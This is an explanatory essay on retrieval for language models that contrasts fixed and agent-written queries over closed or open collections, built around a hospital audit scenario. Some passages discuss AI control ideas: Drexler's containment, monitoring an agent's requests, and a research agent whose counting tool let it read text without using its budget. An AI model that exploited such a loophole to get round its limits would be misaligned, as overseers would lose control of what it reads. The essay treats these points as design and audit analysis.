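# Who writes the query and what can be searched: two separate choices in retrieval for language models

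## Who writes the query, and what can be searched

### Retrieval-augmented generation

A large language model stores what it learns from its training text in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and answers questions from them. Researchers call this store parametric memory. It stops growing when training ends, it contains nothing about a company's own files or yesterday's news, and nobody can trace an answer back to a specific sentence in the training text. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) works around these limits by fetching passages from an external collection and giving them to the model to answer from.

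*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term and described a system whose parts later ones share. The collection was a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts close in meaning, and the stored vectors made up the index. Another network turned each question into a vector. The retriever, the component that takes a query and returns the best-matching passages, picked the passages whose vectors had the largest inner product with the question's vector (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries). During training it returned five or ten passages per question. The generator, a language model named BART with 400 million parameters, took the question and a passage as input and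 generated the answer.

Several passages had to yield one answer, and the system managed this by weighting them. In the simpler of the two versions that Lewis and colleagues built, the probability of an answer a to a question q is

p(a | q) ≈ Σ p(z | q) · p(a | q, z)

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages z. A passage counts for more the better it matches the question, and an answer scores well when well-matched passages make it likely. The default today is cruder. According to Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review of the field, most systems simply paste the question and the passages into the model's input. Retrievers vary too. BM25, an older method that scores passages by the words they share with the query, remains a strong and cheap baseline, and Tang and colleagues consider it often the safer choice for identifiers and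 proper names.

Because the collection sits outside the model, an operator can replace it without retraining the model. Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 world leadership positions whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the same model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?", once with an index of the 2016 Wikipedia and once with an index of the 2018 Wikipedia. With the index from the right year, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the index from the wrong year, it named 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. A record of such a system's answers therefore means little without the version of the collection it used.

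### Two choices

The designer of a retrieval system for a language model makes two choices. The first is who writes the search queries, which can be a program following rules set in advance or the model itself as it works on the question. The second is what the queries can search, which can be a closed, curated collection or the open web. Either option for the first choice can be combined with either option for the second, but people often treat the two as linked and use "agentic search" to mean a model browsing the internet.

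To keep the two choices separate, let C_v be version v of the collection, q the user's question, and q_1 to q_n the searches that the system runs to answer it. The exposed set E contains every passage that reached the model's input. If the system passes all its search results to the model, E is the union of what q_1 to q_n returned from C_v. If it filters the results first, E is smaller, since the passages it dropped could not influence the model. In Lewis and colleagues' system, n is 1 and q_1 is q, so E is a single batch of passages.

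In a fixed pipeline, the designer writes the rule for each search beforehand. The rule can be as simple as "search once with the user's own words" or have many steps. In agentic search, the model writes each q_i after reading the question, its earlier queries and their results. The model also decides when to stop searching, so nobody knows n until the run ends.

Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), put this formally. At each step a policy, which the language model implements, picks the next action from what the working memory holds so far: retrieve with some query, reason, use another tool, or stop. A retrieval adds passages to the memory, and the next choice depends on the enlarged memory. They name four properties that a system must have to count as agentic RAG:

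- a feedback loop that allows several steps before the final answer
- queries that arise at run time from the evolving memory
- retrieval as an explicit tool call
- a memory that lasts through the whole run

All four concern control. In the formalism, the collection is only a source that the model can partly observe, and it could be a folder of manuals or the web.

Tang and colleagues classify a system as agentic or fixed by who decides the control flow, and they count many systems that search over several rounds as fixed. IRCoT, for instance, retrieves, has the model write a step of reasoning, uses that step as the next query, and repeats. The model writes the words of each query, but the designer decided that there would be another search and where its words would come from. FLARE is harder to classify. It searches whenever the model is unsure of its next sentence, so the timing of the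 search depends on the model's state, but the designer wrote the rule that triggers it. Tang and colleagues class FLARE with the iterative pipelines. Mishra and colleagues also exclude it from agentic RAG, because it fills local gaps during a single pass of writing and cannot go back, discard a bad result and try another query.

A closed, versioned corpus is a collection whose contents are listed and change only through recorded releases, so an operator can restore any past state. The web is open in that nobody can list it, it changes all the time, and the operator doesn't control it, so a web search has no version v to record.

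Some surveys merge the two choices. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of agent that plans, searches and then writes a report "grounded in web-based evidence", and it calls one of the agent's four stages web exploration. But its formula for the query-writing stage does not include the web. New queries depend on the plan, the current sub-goal and the evidence gathered so far. The survey lists Search-R1 under the query-writing stage, and that system's developers ran it on an old copy of Wikipedia.

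### The four combinations

Two choices with two answers each give four kinds of system, and working examples of all four exist.

In classic RAG, a fixed program writes the query and searches a closed collection. A company that uses this method to answer staff questions from its manuals builds the same kind of system as Lewis and colleagues, with different documents.

In *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022) used a fixed program to search the open web. They wanted broader and fresher material than a Wikipedia snapshot and accepted noisier text in exchange. The program sends the user's question word for word to Google Search, fetches the top 20 pages, splits them into six-sentence paragraphs and ranks the paragraphs by the words they share with the question. The language model then generates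 four answers from each of the 50 best paragraphs, and the program keeps the highest-scoring of the 200 answers.

The model writes none of the queries in this design, which limits what the system can find. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, the 50 paragraphs contained the right answer 85.0% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents, the figure was 55.5%. One HotpotQA question asks how Yeshahework Yilma's mother was related to the man who was Ethiopia's emperor from 1930 to 1974. A searcher has to learn who the mother was before writing a useful query about that relationship, and a program that searches only with the original question cannot do this.

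An agent can do this without the web. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gave language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters a tool for searching a 2018 snapshot of Wikipedia. The model first writes out some reasoning and then, if it lacks a fact, writes a query between two special markers. A program runs the query and pastes the three best passages into the text, and the model continues writing. The prompt sets no limit on the number of searches, but the loop ends when the model gives an answer or uses up a fixed budget of actions. E therefore holds at most three passages per search, all from the 2018 snapshot.

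Jin and colleagues trained the models by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer matched the reference answer. The 7-billion model learned to search more often as training went on. The reward did not encourage sensible or readable queries, which matters to anyone who later has to follow the search trail. To keep training stable, Jin and colleagues left the retrieved passages out of the training signal, so training shaped the model's own words and queries and did not teach it to reproduce Wikipedia. Although they write of "real-time retrieval", a model in this set-up cannot look up anything that happened after 2018. Frozen collections are also used for testing, as in BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for search agents.

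The agent that searches the open web is the commercial form that most people know. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes the 2026 version of the feature, in which the model proposes a research plan that the user can edit before work begins. By default, the agent can search the public web and any files the user uploads. The finished report includes citations, a list of the sources used and a history of the agent's activity. Users can interrupt a run and change which sources the agent may search, so the knowledge boundary (the stated set of documents from which retrieved evidence can come) can change while the agent is working on a single answer.

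The same kind of agent can also run without the web. OpenAI's *deep research* guide for developers requires at least one data source and offers three: web search, remote servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data), and file search over an operator's own indexed documents. An operator who enables only file search gets an agent that searches a private collection and still writes its own queries. The operator decides whether that collection has versions. Developers can also cap the total number of tool calls, which limits n but not how the model words its queries.

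| | Closed collection | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed pipeline** | Classic RAG over company documents; Lewis and colleagues searched a Wikipedia copy of December 2018 once, with the user's question | Lazaridou and colleagues sent the question word for word to Google Search and read the top 20 pages |
| **Agentic search** | Search-R1: the model of Jin and colleagues writes its own queries over a 2018 Wikipedia copy, three passages per search | ChatGPT's deep research: the model searches the public web by default, under a plan that the user can edit (OpenAI) |

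Real systems also fall between the cells. In query rewriting, a model rephrases the user's question before a single scheduled search, so it controls only the wording. In routing, a classifier decides for each question whether to search not at all, once or in several rounds. A ChatGPT user can limit deep research to a list of websites, but the content of those sites can still change. One run can mix private and public sources, as in the example in OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API*, where the agent fetches an organisation's internal studies of the drug semaglutide through an MCP server.

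### One question in four systems

Suppose a hospital doctor asks what dose of a certain anticoagulant to give an adult with severe kidney disease. The kidneys clear many drugs from the blood, so the right dose often depends on how well they work. The hospital keeps its dosing guidelines as dated releases, and the current one is the June release, which here plays the part of C_v. (Lewis and colleagues themselves suggested a medical index as a good use of RAG.)

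With classic RAG, the program searches the June release using the doctor's words and gives the three best passages to the model. If one of them includes the line on severe kidney disease, the doctor gets a sound answer. If the doctor typed a brand name and the guideline uses only the generic name, the search may miss the right page, and the program doesn't search again. Everyone who types the same words gets the same three passages until the June release or its index changes.

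When the fixed program searches the web, it sends the same words to a search engine and collects the top 20 pages. These may include the current national guideline, the guideline it replaced, and a leaflet from a country where the licensed dose is different. The same search may return different pages next week.

An agent that searches the June release starts with a similar search, learns from the results that the dose depends on creatinine clearance (a measure of kidney function), and searches again for how the hospital wants staff to calculate it. It then looks for a separate rule for patients on dialysis, finds one, and stops. All the passages come from the June release, though another run on the same question might use different searches. If a regulator issued a warning about the drug in August, the agent can't find it in the June release, however well it words its queries.

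On the web, the same agent can follow the same trail across any site. It may find the August warning, but it may also take its number from a forum post or from a page that somebody wrote to mislead such systems.

### Three audit questions

Suppose the system's answer gave the doctor a wrong dose, and the hospital's safety officer has to find out why. She needs to know what the system could have read, what it did read, and what its answer was based on.

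| | What could it have read? | What did it read? | What did its answer rest on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed pipeline, closed collection** | The June release, document by document | One batch of passages, which she can obtain again by repeating the search | Uncertain: the passages, the model's memory or both |
| **Fixed pipeline, open web** | Whatever the search engine had indexed that day; nobody at the hospital can list it | The top pages, if the program saved their text | Uncertain, as above |
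| **Agentic search, closed collection** | The June release, document by document | A varying number of passages, which she can look up if the system kept a trace | Uncertain, with more passages to weigh |
| **Agentic search, open web** | Any page that the search tool could reach | Whatever the trace shows, if it includes copies of the pages | Uncertain; citations give her somewhere to start |

What the model could have read depends only on the collection. A closed release gives the officer a finite list that she can check for the error without knowing anything about the model. Designs that build AI out of many bounded services, such as K. Eric Drexler's, call for a body of knowledge that can be inspected this way. If the model searches the web, she can only say what the search tool allowed. Letting the model write the queries doesn't change what it could have read, because an agent confined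 to the June release cannot read outside it.

Both choices affect what the officer needs to answer "what did it read?" With classic RAG over a closed release, E follows from the question, the release and the index, so she can work it out afterwards without running the language model. Once the model writes the queries, she needs a trace of the queries, the results, the passages opened, and the versions of the model, index and corpus. Over a closed release, the trace can be short because a passage's identifier is enough to retrieve its text. Web pages can change after the model reads them, so a trace of a web search has to include the text itself. OpenAI's deep research provides part of this trace. Its output to developers lists each web search, each page the model opened, each search within a page, and the searches over an operator's own files, but a list of page visits doesn't record what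 the pages contained at the time.

Neither choice determines whether an answer comes from the retrieved passages or from the language model's parametric memory, since the model can draw on both. Lewis and colleagues looked at the Natural Questions for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer. A system that could only copy from the passages would get none of these right, but theirs got 11.8% right. They point out that some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages, but some came from memory. They also found evidence of memory when the system wrote quiz questions about Hemingway. It relied on the retrieved passages for the first word of a book title, then made little use of them to finish the title. BART on its own could also finish the title when given the opening words.

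Lazaridou and colleagues found that their system's answer appeared somewhere in the text retrieved from web pages for 89.4% of the Natural Questions and 70.5% of the HotpotQA questions. The officer would not find the other HotpotQA answers, about three in ten, in those pages. Even a match is weak evidence by itself that the model used the passage, because it may already have known the fact. In the hospital, any of the four systems could have the right line of the June release in E and still give a dose from an older guideline that the model had seen in training.

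## The case that a closed corpus is enough, whoever writes the queries

On this view, an operator can make a system auditable by closing the collection, without also scripting the searches. The model can write any query, because no query can retrieve a document that is not in the collection.

### Why a service needs a boundary

People wanted such a boundary before retrieval-augmented generation existed. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI need not be one general agent with its own goals. He expected it to arrive as a growing set of services, which he called comprehensive AI services. According to a short definition on the forum LessWrong, an AI service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

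Drexler assumed that neural networks would stay opaque, so he looked for controls that work from outside, such as limiting the information a system has. He argued that information absent from a system's inputs "in both training and use" will be absent from its outputs. Inference can extend what a system has been given, but only so far. Nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. The limit also holds for a chain of components, since a component cannot pass on information it never had, however the components encode their messages. Drexler held that this applies at any level of intelligence. His controls include "knowledge metering", which bounds the scope of the information a system receives, and restarting from a saved checkpoint, which controls what it retains.

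Drexler was not writing about retrieval, and his report came out a year before Lewis and colleagues introduced the term RAG, so applying his argument to a searchable collection is an inference. Only the "use" half of his condition applies, because closing the collection controls what new text reaches the model while it works but can't remove what the model already holds in its parametric memory.

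Drexler also did not think that a bounded task requires a system that knows little. His example is machine translation, where a good system needs to know about sport, technical subjects and human motives, even though its task is still only to turn one text into another. Broad knowledge helps a search agent too. A model that already knows that kidney function affects dosing will write better queries about the anticoagulant, so the hospital has good reason to use a broadly trained model and limit only the documents it searches.

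Drexler also argued that competitive AI capabilities "will not be boxed", because there will always be more AI capacity in the world than inside any one confined system. The boundary therefore limits only one service. The hospital can confine its own agent to the June release, but the doctor can still ask a different system the same question on her phone.

One of his suggestions is even a reason to let the model search. He proposed monitoring which resources a system calls on, as a clue to what it is trying to do. A system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food, so a request for help with synthesising neurotoxins should trigger a warning. An agent's queries provide this kind of clue, whereas classic RAG records little beyond the doctor's own question.

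*FieldGuide* (2026), which describes a set of tools for exploring document collections, takes the idea further. Its main search tool requires the agent either to name a scope, such as one branch of a topic tree, or to explicitly request a search of the whole collection. The tools also limit how much text they return at once and record which document and page it came from. If the hospital's agent had searched only the branch on children's doses for an adult patient, the log would show that.

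Drexler listed these controls as options and did not claim that any of them would be enough. The case for a closed corpus needs a more precise argument about what the boundary guarantees.

### Systems of components

Keeping knowledge in a separate component also makes it easier to control who sees what. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) define a compound system as one that handles a task with several interacting parts, such as models, retrievers and other tools. A model sees its whole training set during training, so developers have to build any access controls around it, for example with a retriever that fetches only the files each user is allowed to open. The program around the model can also filter its output, add citations or check facts, and Zaharia and colleagues argue that these features give developers more control and users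 more reason to trust the system. They report that their colleagues at the data company Databricks found some form of RAG in 60% of the language-model applications that businesses were running.

These benefits don't depend on who writes the queries. An access rule applies to the retriever's results whether a program or a model wrote the query, and a citation points to the same passage either way. Zaharia and colleagues don't settle whether ordinary code or an AI model should drive the control logic. Their examples include RAG and ChatGPT Plus, in which the model determines when to call a web browser.

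They acknowledge that developers find it harder to track and debug an agent that takes a varying number of steps. They argue from engineering experience and from examples of strong performance. They do not test whether citations make users trust the right answers, so their article is better support for keeping a separate, controllable collection than for any claim about reliability.

### The containment argument

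The guarantee itself is simple. Suppose the operator gives the model a set of tools, and every tool reads only C_v. Call the passages that the i-th search returns R_i. Whatever the query q_i was, R_i lies inside C_v. After n searches, the exposed set can therefore contain nothing from outside:

E ⊆ R_1 ∪ R_2 ∪ … ∪ R_n ⊆ C_v

The result holds however the queries are worded and however many searches the model runs. It also holds whether the model is skilled or poor, and even if it has misunderstood the question. Classic RAG over the same release has the same bound.

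With containment, the safety officer knows what the system could have read, which also helps her narrow down the source of an error. If she searches the June release for the wrong dose and doesn't find it, the model didn't copy it from a retrieved document, so it came from the model's training, a miscalculation from other figures, or the doctor's question.

If the wrong dose does appear in the release, she still needs to know whether the agent read that page and whether its answer relied on it. Closing the collection also doesn't remove errors already in it, such as a mistake made by the hospital's own committee.

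The argument rests on four premises:

- Every tool the model can call reads only C_v.
- C_v stays the same from the first search to the last.
- The index returns only text that C_v contains.
- The model cannot add text that later searches will return.

**Confined tools.** Suppose the hospital adds a drug-interaction checker that consults an outside website. The checker's reply enters the model's input, so the officer can no longer treat the June release as a complete list of what the model could have read.

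Checking what a tool is for doesn't establish what it can return. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes an agent that looked for flaws in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a large collection of web text. The agent had a fixed budget for reading documents and a tool for counting them that didn't count against that budget. The counting tool turned out to accept queries that returned the opening characters of documents, so the agent could in principle read text without using its budget, and the researchers had to check every logged call to the tool. The text still came from the same collection, so the agent stayed within the closed corpus. But a tool for counting hospital admissions could expose doctors' private notes in the same way, and those notes are outside the June release.

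General-purpose tools need even more care. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), the agent searches raw files from a command line, using text-matching programs and short scripts instead of a retriever or index. An agent with a command line can usually read any file its user account can read, so the hospital would have to restrict that account to the folder holding the June release and cut off its network access.

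Suppose the hospital publishes its July release while the agent is working, changing both the formula for estimating kidney function and the cut-offs that go with it. If the agent reads the old formula and then the new cut-offs, it may recommend a dose that neither release supports. A single search of one release avoids this problem, but an agent that searches several times can mix releases unless the operator keeps the corpus fixed to the release on which the run began.

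The index can also stop matching the documents. If staff load the June release but forget to rebuild an index that stores its own copy of the passages, a search will return the May wording.

Some indexes contain text that does not appear in the original documents. Tang and colleagues describe systems that organise a collection as a graph of connected facts, then retrieve either a summary of one region of the graph or a path of statements that a program extracted from the documents. If a summary of the kidney chapter omits the exception for dialysis patients, the agent may follow a sentence that is not in any guideline. An operator can avoid this by using the summaries only to find pages and showing the model the original text.

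The agent should not write its own notes back into the collection. Suppose it answers a question about a dialysis patient and saves the note "halve the dose in kidney disease". A week later, another doctor's search returns the note, and the agent applies it to a patient who isn't on dialysis. The officer then finds a rule in the collection that no committee approved.

Some systems deliberately add to the collection they search. *Evolve* (2026) replaces the static collection with a store of knowledge that grows from one session to the next. It makes only one retrieval pass per query, so its search is much less autonomous than an agent's, but what it can search still changes. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a system with a fixed search procedure has a fixed body of knowledge.

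Writing back can be more systematic. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WRITEBACK-RAG*, used training questions to find cases where retrieval had improved a model's answer. For each of these questions, a language model merged the passages that had helped into one short new passage. On Natural Questions, 12,295 of the 79,168 training questions qualified. Four RAG methods then searched the new passages along with the old ones. Scores rose in all 48 combinations of method, test set and language model, by an average of 2.14 percentage points.

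The new passages were kept in a separate index, which an operator can replace or roll back without touching the original collection. This suggests how a hospital could allow write-back and still limit what can be searched. It would record a version w of the added passages, W_w, alongside the June release, and E would lie inside C_v ∪ W_w. The officer would again have a finite list, but a model would have written part of it, and somebody would have to check that part against the guidelines.

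### Letting the agent change the index

Tang and colleagues observe that an agent chooses whether to search and what to search for, but never what the collection contains. In the systems they examined, somebody assembled the collection beforehand and the agent did not modify it. For an auditor, this is what makes containment work, though Tang and colleagues treat it as a limitation.

Tang and colleagues reason that an agent trained with one index learns a search strategy suited to that index. Search-R1, for example, learned to search a single copy of Wikipedia through a single retriever. A different index might have allowed a better strategy, but nobody looked for the best combination of index and strategy. AutoGraph-R1 has the opposite gap. Its training improves how a model builds a graph of facts from documents, while the retrieval and answering components stay frozen. Tang and colleagues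 conclude that the next step is to let the agent control indexing.

How much this would weaken the boundary depends on what the agent may change. In the mildest version, it changes only the labels by which a search finds a document. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Search Index*, built such a system. Each document d has a set of keys K(d), which are pieces of text that represent it in the index. The document's score for a query q is that of its best-matching key:

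s(q, d) = max rel(q, k), taken over the keys k in K(d)

where rel measures how well the query and the key match. A language model generates plausible queries from a sample of documents, looks at what the retriever returns for them, and rewrites keys that fail to distinguish their documents from similar ones. The system keeps a rewritten key only if the document supports it, it captures something specific to that document, and it overlaps less with competing keys than the old ones did. The documents themselves do not change.

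As a search agent on BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-OSS-120B answered 31.1% of questions correctly with the standard BM25 index and 58.9% with the rewritten one. It also made fewer searches, averaging 16.6 instead of 21.2. Accuracy rose less with a stronger retriever that compares meanings, from 44.9% to 55.2%.

Containment still holds after this kind of change, because the search still returns original documents. The agent can find different documents, though. Lee and colleagues always keep the original text as one of the keys, so no document scores lower than it did at the start, but its rank can still fall if other documents gain better keys. If the hospital's page on dialysis drops from third place to fourth and the agent sees three results per search, the agent may miss the page even though it is still in the June release. The officer would need to know which version of the index was in use as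 well as which release.

Lee and colleagues improved their index before the agents saw the test questions, so an operator could do the same, then freeze the rewritten index and make it part of the release.

Tang and colleagues use "indexing" for everything that prepares a collection for search, so their recommendation could extend much further. An agent that decided where to split documents could separate a dose from its exception, although every piece would still come from the collection. If the agent added its own summaries and retrieved those, the index would no longer be faithful. If it chose which documents to add or remove, it would be setting the boundary, and the officer would have to audit those choices too.

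Training could make this worse, because a reward for correct answers alone does not favour an index that a person can inspect. Tang and colleagues cite no system that trains the index and the search strategy together, so the benefit of full control is still a conjecture. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that an operator can get a substantial gain from better keys alone, without letting the agent decide what the collection contains.

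### A built example

Bhattacharya and Som (2025) describe AISAC, a system at Argonne National Laboratory that comes close to a closed corpus with a free searcher. Its "driver" agents plan and delegate, and its "helper" agents run searches and other tools. The operator assigns each helper a collection shared across the project, a private collection for that helper's speciality, or both, and the helper can query only those documents.

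AISAC enforces the division of labour in the program that runs the agents. A driver has no connection for calling tools, so it cannot call one whatever it writes. An instruction in the prompt would work only if the model obeyed it. The containment argument requires the same kind of enforcement because it has to hold for any query a model might produce.

Set against the four premises, the design has strong defaults and some openings:

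| Premise | What AISAC does | How a project could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Confined tools | Limits each helper to its assigned collections and tool families | The standard tools include web search and scientific databases; offline mode turns them off |
| Fixed corpus | Builds or refreshes an index only when a user takes explicit action | A project can register index refresh as a tool for its agents, and the system cannot yet pin a dataset to a version |
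| Faithful index | Uses a digital fingerprint of each file to find changes when a user refreshes the index | If nobody refreshes the index after a file changes, searches can rely on old text |
| No writing back | Keeps temporary analysis results out of the index | Agents can save notes that carry over to later sessions |

The saved notes are outside the search index, but an agent that reads an old note still receives text that is not in C_v, just as it would from an outside tool. AISAC can also run code that agents write. It checks the code first and blocks access to files and the network, but Bhattacharya and Som acknowledge that the check can miss code that generates more code as it runs.

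A hospital that adopted this design for its guidelines would therefore have to switch on offline mode, leave index refresh to staff, disable the saved notes and record the release itself. Scientists at Argonne already use AISAC in combustion science, materials research and energy process safety. Bhattacharya and Som have not yet published an evaluation of how well it does these tasks, so nobody outside the laboratory can tell how much the restrictions reduce the quality of its answers.

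## The case for fixing the queries as well

A closed corpus gives the safety officer a complete list of what the agent could have read. People who take a stricter view think the operator should also settle in advance how the system selects passages. The June release may hold thousands of passages, and the model sees a small fraction of them, so a wrong answer can come from a bad selection even if every document is sound.

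### Searches that other people can repeat

Professional searchers hold this view most clearly. A systematic review gathers all the studies on one question, such as whether a drug works, and combines their results, often as the basis for clinical guidelines. Reviewers usually search with Boolean queries, which join words with AND and OR and return every record that fits, and they must publish these queries with the review. Patent examiners search for earlier publications that would show that an invention isn't new. Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury (2026), in *Domain-specific Information Retrieval*, explain why both groups need control over their searches. A review that misses a study can reach the wrong conclusion about a treatment, and a patent search that misses a document can have legal consequences. They separate three things that people expect of a reproducible search:

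- Someone who enters the same query in the same search engine at a later date gets the same results.
- Someone who passes a query on to a colleague can trust that the colleague will see the same results.
- A query published with a review or a patent search leads to a fixed set of results.

Like a reader who has only the published query, the hospital's safety officer wasn't there when the search ran.

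*PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021) lists 16 items to report about the searches behind a review. Reviewers have to name each database and the platform they searched it on, give the date of the last search, describe any limits such as language, and state how many records each source returned. They must also include every search strategy "copied and pasted exactly as run", because a paraphrase can lose details such as which fields the query covered. Rethlefsen and colleagues warn that readers who cannot reproduce a search may suspect the reviewers of bias.

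Boolean queries suit this purpose because a record either matches or doesn't, whatever else the database contains. A ranked search is harder to repeat. BM25, for example, gives a word more weight the fewer passages contain it:

w = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose the hospital's guidelines consist of 1,000 passages, of which 10 contain "dialysis" and 100 contain "dose". "Dialysis" gets a weight of 4.6 and "dose" a weight of 2.3. The hospital then adds 90 passages on dialysis equipment, none of which mentions doses. The weight of "dialysis" falls to 2.4, while that of "dose" barely moves. For the query "dialysis dose", a passage with one mention of "dialysis" used to rank above a passage of the same length with two mentions of "dose". Now it ranks below, although nobody edited either passage.

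*Reproducible Hybrid Time-Travel Retrieval in Evolving Corpora* (Staudinger, Piroi and Rauber, 2024) describes a system that can repeat ranked searches even after the collection has changed. An ordinary search engine answers live queries, while a second database records when each version of a document entered and left the collection. The database also stores every query with its time and a hash, a short code computed from the list of results. To repeat a search, the system recalculates the word weights as they stood at the time of the original query, runs the query again and compares the new hash with the stored one.

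Staudinger and colleagues tested their method on German Wikipedia articles, adding 20,000 at a time up to 520,000 and running 400 BM25 queries after each addition. The live engine and the second database ranked the results differently in one of 10,400 cases, where two documents with nearly equal scores swapped places, and the hash revealed the mismatch. With the full collection, the live engine took 80 milliseconds per query and the second database about 20 seconds, which is still fast enough for an audit. They left retrievers that compare meanings to future work. The method is needed for a collection that changes every day, but not for a hospital that archives each release together with its index.

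In practice, many published searches are incompletely reported and hard to reproduce. Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, examined 453 database searches from 100 reviews. Only 22 of the searches (4.9%) were reported with all six details the team considered essential. (Verberne and colleagues mistakenly give this 5% as the share that could be repeated.) The team could repeat 47 searches (10.4%) and get a number of records within 10% of the original. Only one review met this standard for all its searches.

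Missing information explains much of this. The team could compare record counts for only 88 searches, and 47 of those came within 10%. They didn't check whether the records were the same, and PRISMA-S was so new that most of the reviewers had probably not used it. Still, a published query is of little use without the exact database, platform and date. The operator of a closed corpus controls all of these and can have a program record them.

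### What an operator can test before release

Fixing the queries also lets engineers test the search before anyone relies on it. The officer can work out a fixed pipeline's E after a mistake, and if the retriever is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, the hospital can work it out beforehand too. It can write 500 test questions, compute E for each one overnight, and check that it includes the page a pharmacist would want. When the July release is ready, the hospital computes the sets again, and the pharmacist reads only those that changed. *Engineering the RAG Stack* (Wampler, Nielson and Seddighi, 2026) lists "predictable execution" as the benefit of a static pipeline and inflexibility as its drawback.

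These tests cover only questions that somebody thought of. A fixed pipeline always searches by the same rule, but the doctor still types the question, and an unusual wording produces a set of results that nobody has checked. A systematic review also fixes the query.

An agent that makes 20 searches of five passages each may see up to 100 passages, which it chooses during the run. The hospital can't compute that set beforehand, so it can only sample it. Suppose the agent misses the dialysis page in 5% of runs. If the hospital tests the question 20 times, there is a 36% chance that the agent finds the page every time and the problem goes unnoticed. To be 95% confident that the agent misses the page in fewer than 1% of runs, the hospital would need about 300 runs without a miss. Testing all 500 questions to that standard would take 150,000 runs, and the hospital would have to repeat them for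 a new release or a new model.

Fixed queries also make omissions easier to explain. Suppose a dialysis patient receives the wrong dose, and the family asks why the system didn't consult the dialysis guideline. With a fixed pipeline, the officer can answer that the guideline page ranked fourth and the system gives the model only the top three. She can then change the query's wording and rerun it to confirm what lowered the page's rank.

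An agent's trace can show her whether the searches never returned the page, the agent didn't open it, or it reached the model but didn't affect the answer. But if the agent never searched for "dialysis", she can't find out why. The model may have written out its reasoning, but those reasons may not be what caused the choice, and a second run might include the search.

Some documents are harmful only when read together. A teaching file describes an anonymous patient with a rare disease, and a staff newsletter thanks a named volunteer for a talk about living with that disease. Anyone who reads both can probably identify the patient, but an access rule that checks one document at a time would allow both. Staff could read all 10 pairs among five passages for each test question, but a hundred passages make 4,950 pairs. The agent is also more likely to find the harmful pair, because it can take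 a detail from one document and search for it in the others.

The operator can limit this without scripting the searches. The program that runs the agent's tools can track what the model has been given and withhold newsletters once a patient's file is in E. This works only for combinations that staff have anticipated. Neither this rule nor a fixed pipeline stops a user from asking two separate questions and combining the answers.

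### What fixed queries miss

A fixed query also misses documents, and it misses the same ones for everyone who types those words. A search by brand name, for example, may miss the dosing page. Tang and colleagues describe this problem in systems that choose a search method or rewrite a question before seeing any results. A bad choice still leads to an answer, but the answer is weaker and nothing shows where the loss occurred. An agent that gets poor results can at least try other words.

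A repeatable search can still contain mistakes. In the 2023 study, Rethlefsen and colleagues found 16 fully reported searches that they could repeat, and 10 of them had errors. Some of the errors were typing slips that may not have affected the results, and the team did not assess how good the searches were. The hospital's tests would expose a repeated omission only if somebody wrote a test question with the brand name in it.

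Defenders of agents can also point out that PRISMA-S governs how reviewers report a search, not how they conduct it. An agent's trace can contain its queries exactly as run, along with the dates and counts that human reviewers often leave out. If the retriever is deterministic and the system logged everything a rerun needs, the officer can run the logged queries against the June release and recover E. PRISMA-S even allows methods that nobody can replicate, such as looking through personal files or using the "related articles" feature of the medical database PubMed, as long as reviewers declare them.

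A trace doesn't meet the other two expectations on Verberne and colleagues' list, because the agent may retrieve different passages if a doctor repeats a question tomorrow or a colleague asks it today. The trace also exists only after the search, and the doctor may act on the agent's answer within minutes, whereas readers can object to a review's queries before a hospital changes its practice.

Review teams also revise their queries before fixing them. HEC Montréal's *Systematic Reviews*, a library guide, cites 2023 standards that call for an iterative approach and searches tailored to each database, and it advises teams to document what worked and what didn't. Verberne and colleagues report that even experienced specialists struggle with Boolean queries, which can have dozens of clauses. Adding one OR can greatly enlarge the results, and adding one AND can leave none, so searchers have to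 check the results and adjust. Teams also follow up the references in the papers they find. Much of this resembles what an agent does, but review teams end by settling on a query and publishing it.

### Letting an agent draft the queries

An agent could work in the same order. It would explore the collection and draft the queries, and a program would then run a fixed, published version of them. *ReviewPilot* (2026), a system for preparing systematic reviews, divides the work in this way. One agent turns a description of the research into a query of the form

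Q = (t₁ OR t₂ OR …) AND (u₁ OR u₂ OR …) AND …

where each bracket stands for one condition that a study must meet and the terms inside are alternatives. A separate tool adapts the query to each literature source, runs it, and records the executed query, settings, counts and errors. At the hospital, one bracket would hold the drug's generic and brand names, and another would hold "kidney", "renal" and "creatinine".

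*Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) divides query drafting into steps in which a language model breaks down the aim of the review, identifies the main concepts, adds synonyms and assembles the query. The developers describe the results as transparent, reproducible and high-performing. Anyone can read and rerun such a query, but it may still miss relevant studies. According to *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science* (2026), queries written by language models show potential but involve substantial trade-offs between precision (the share of results that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant documents that the search finds).

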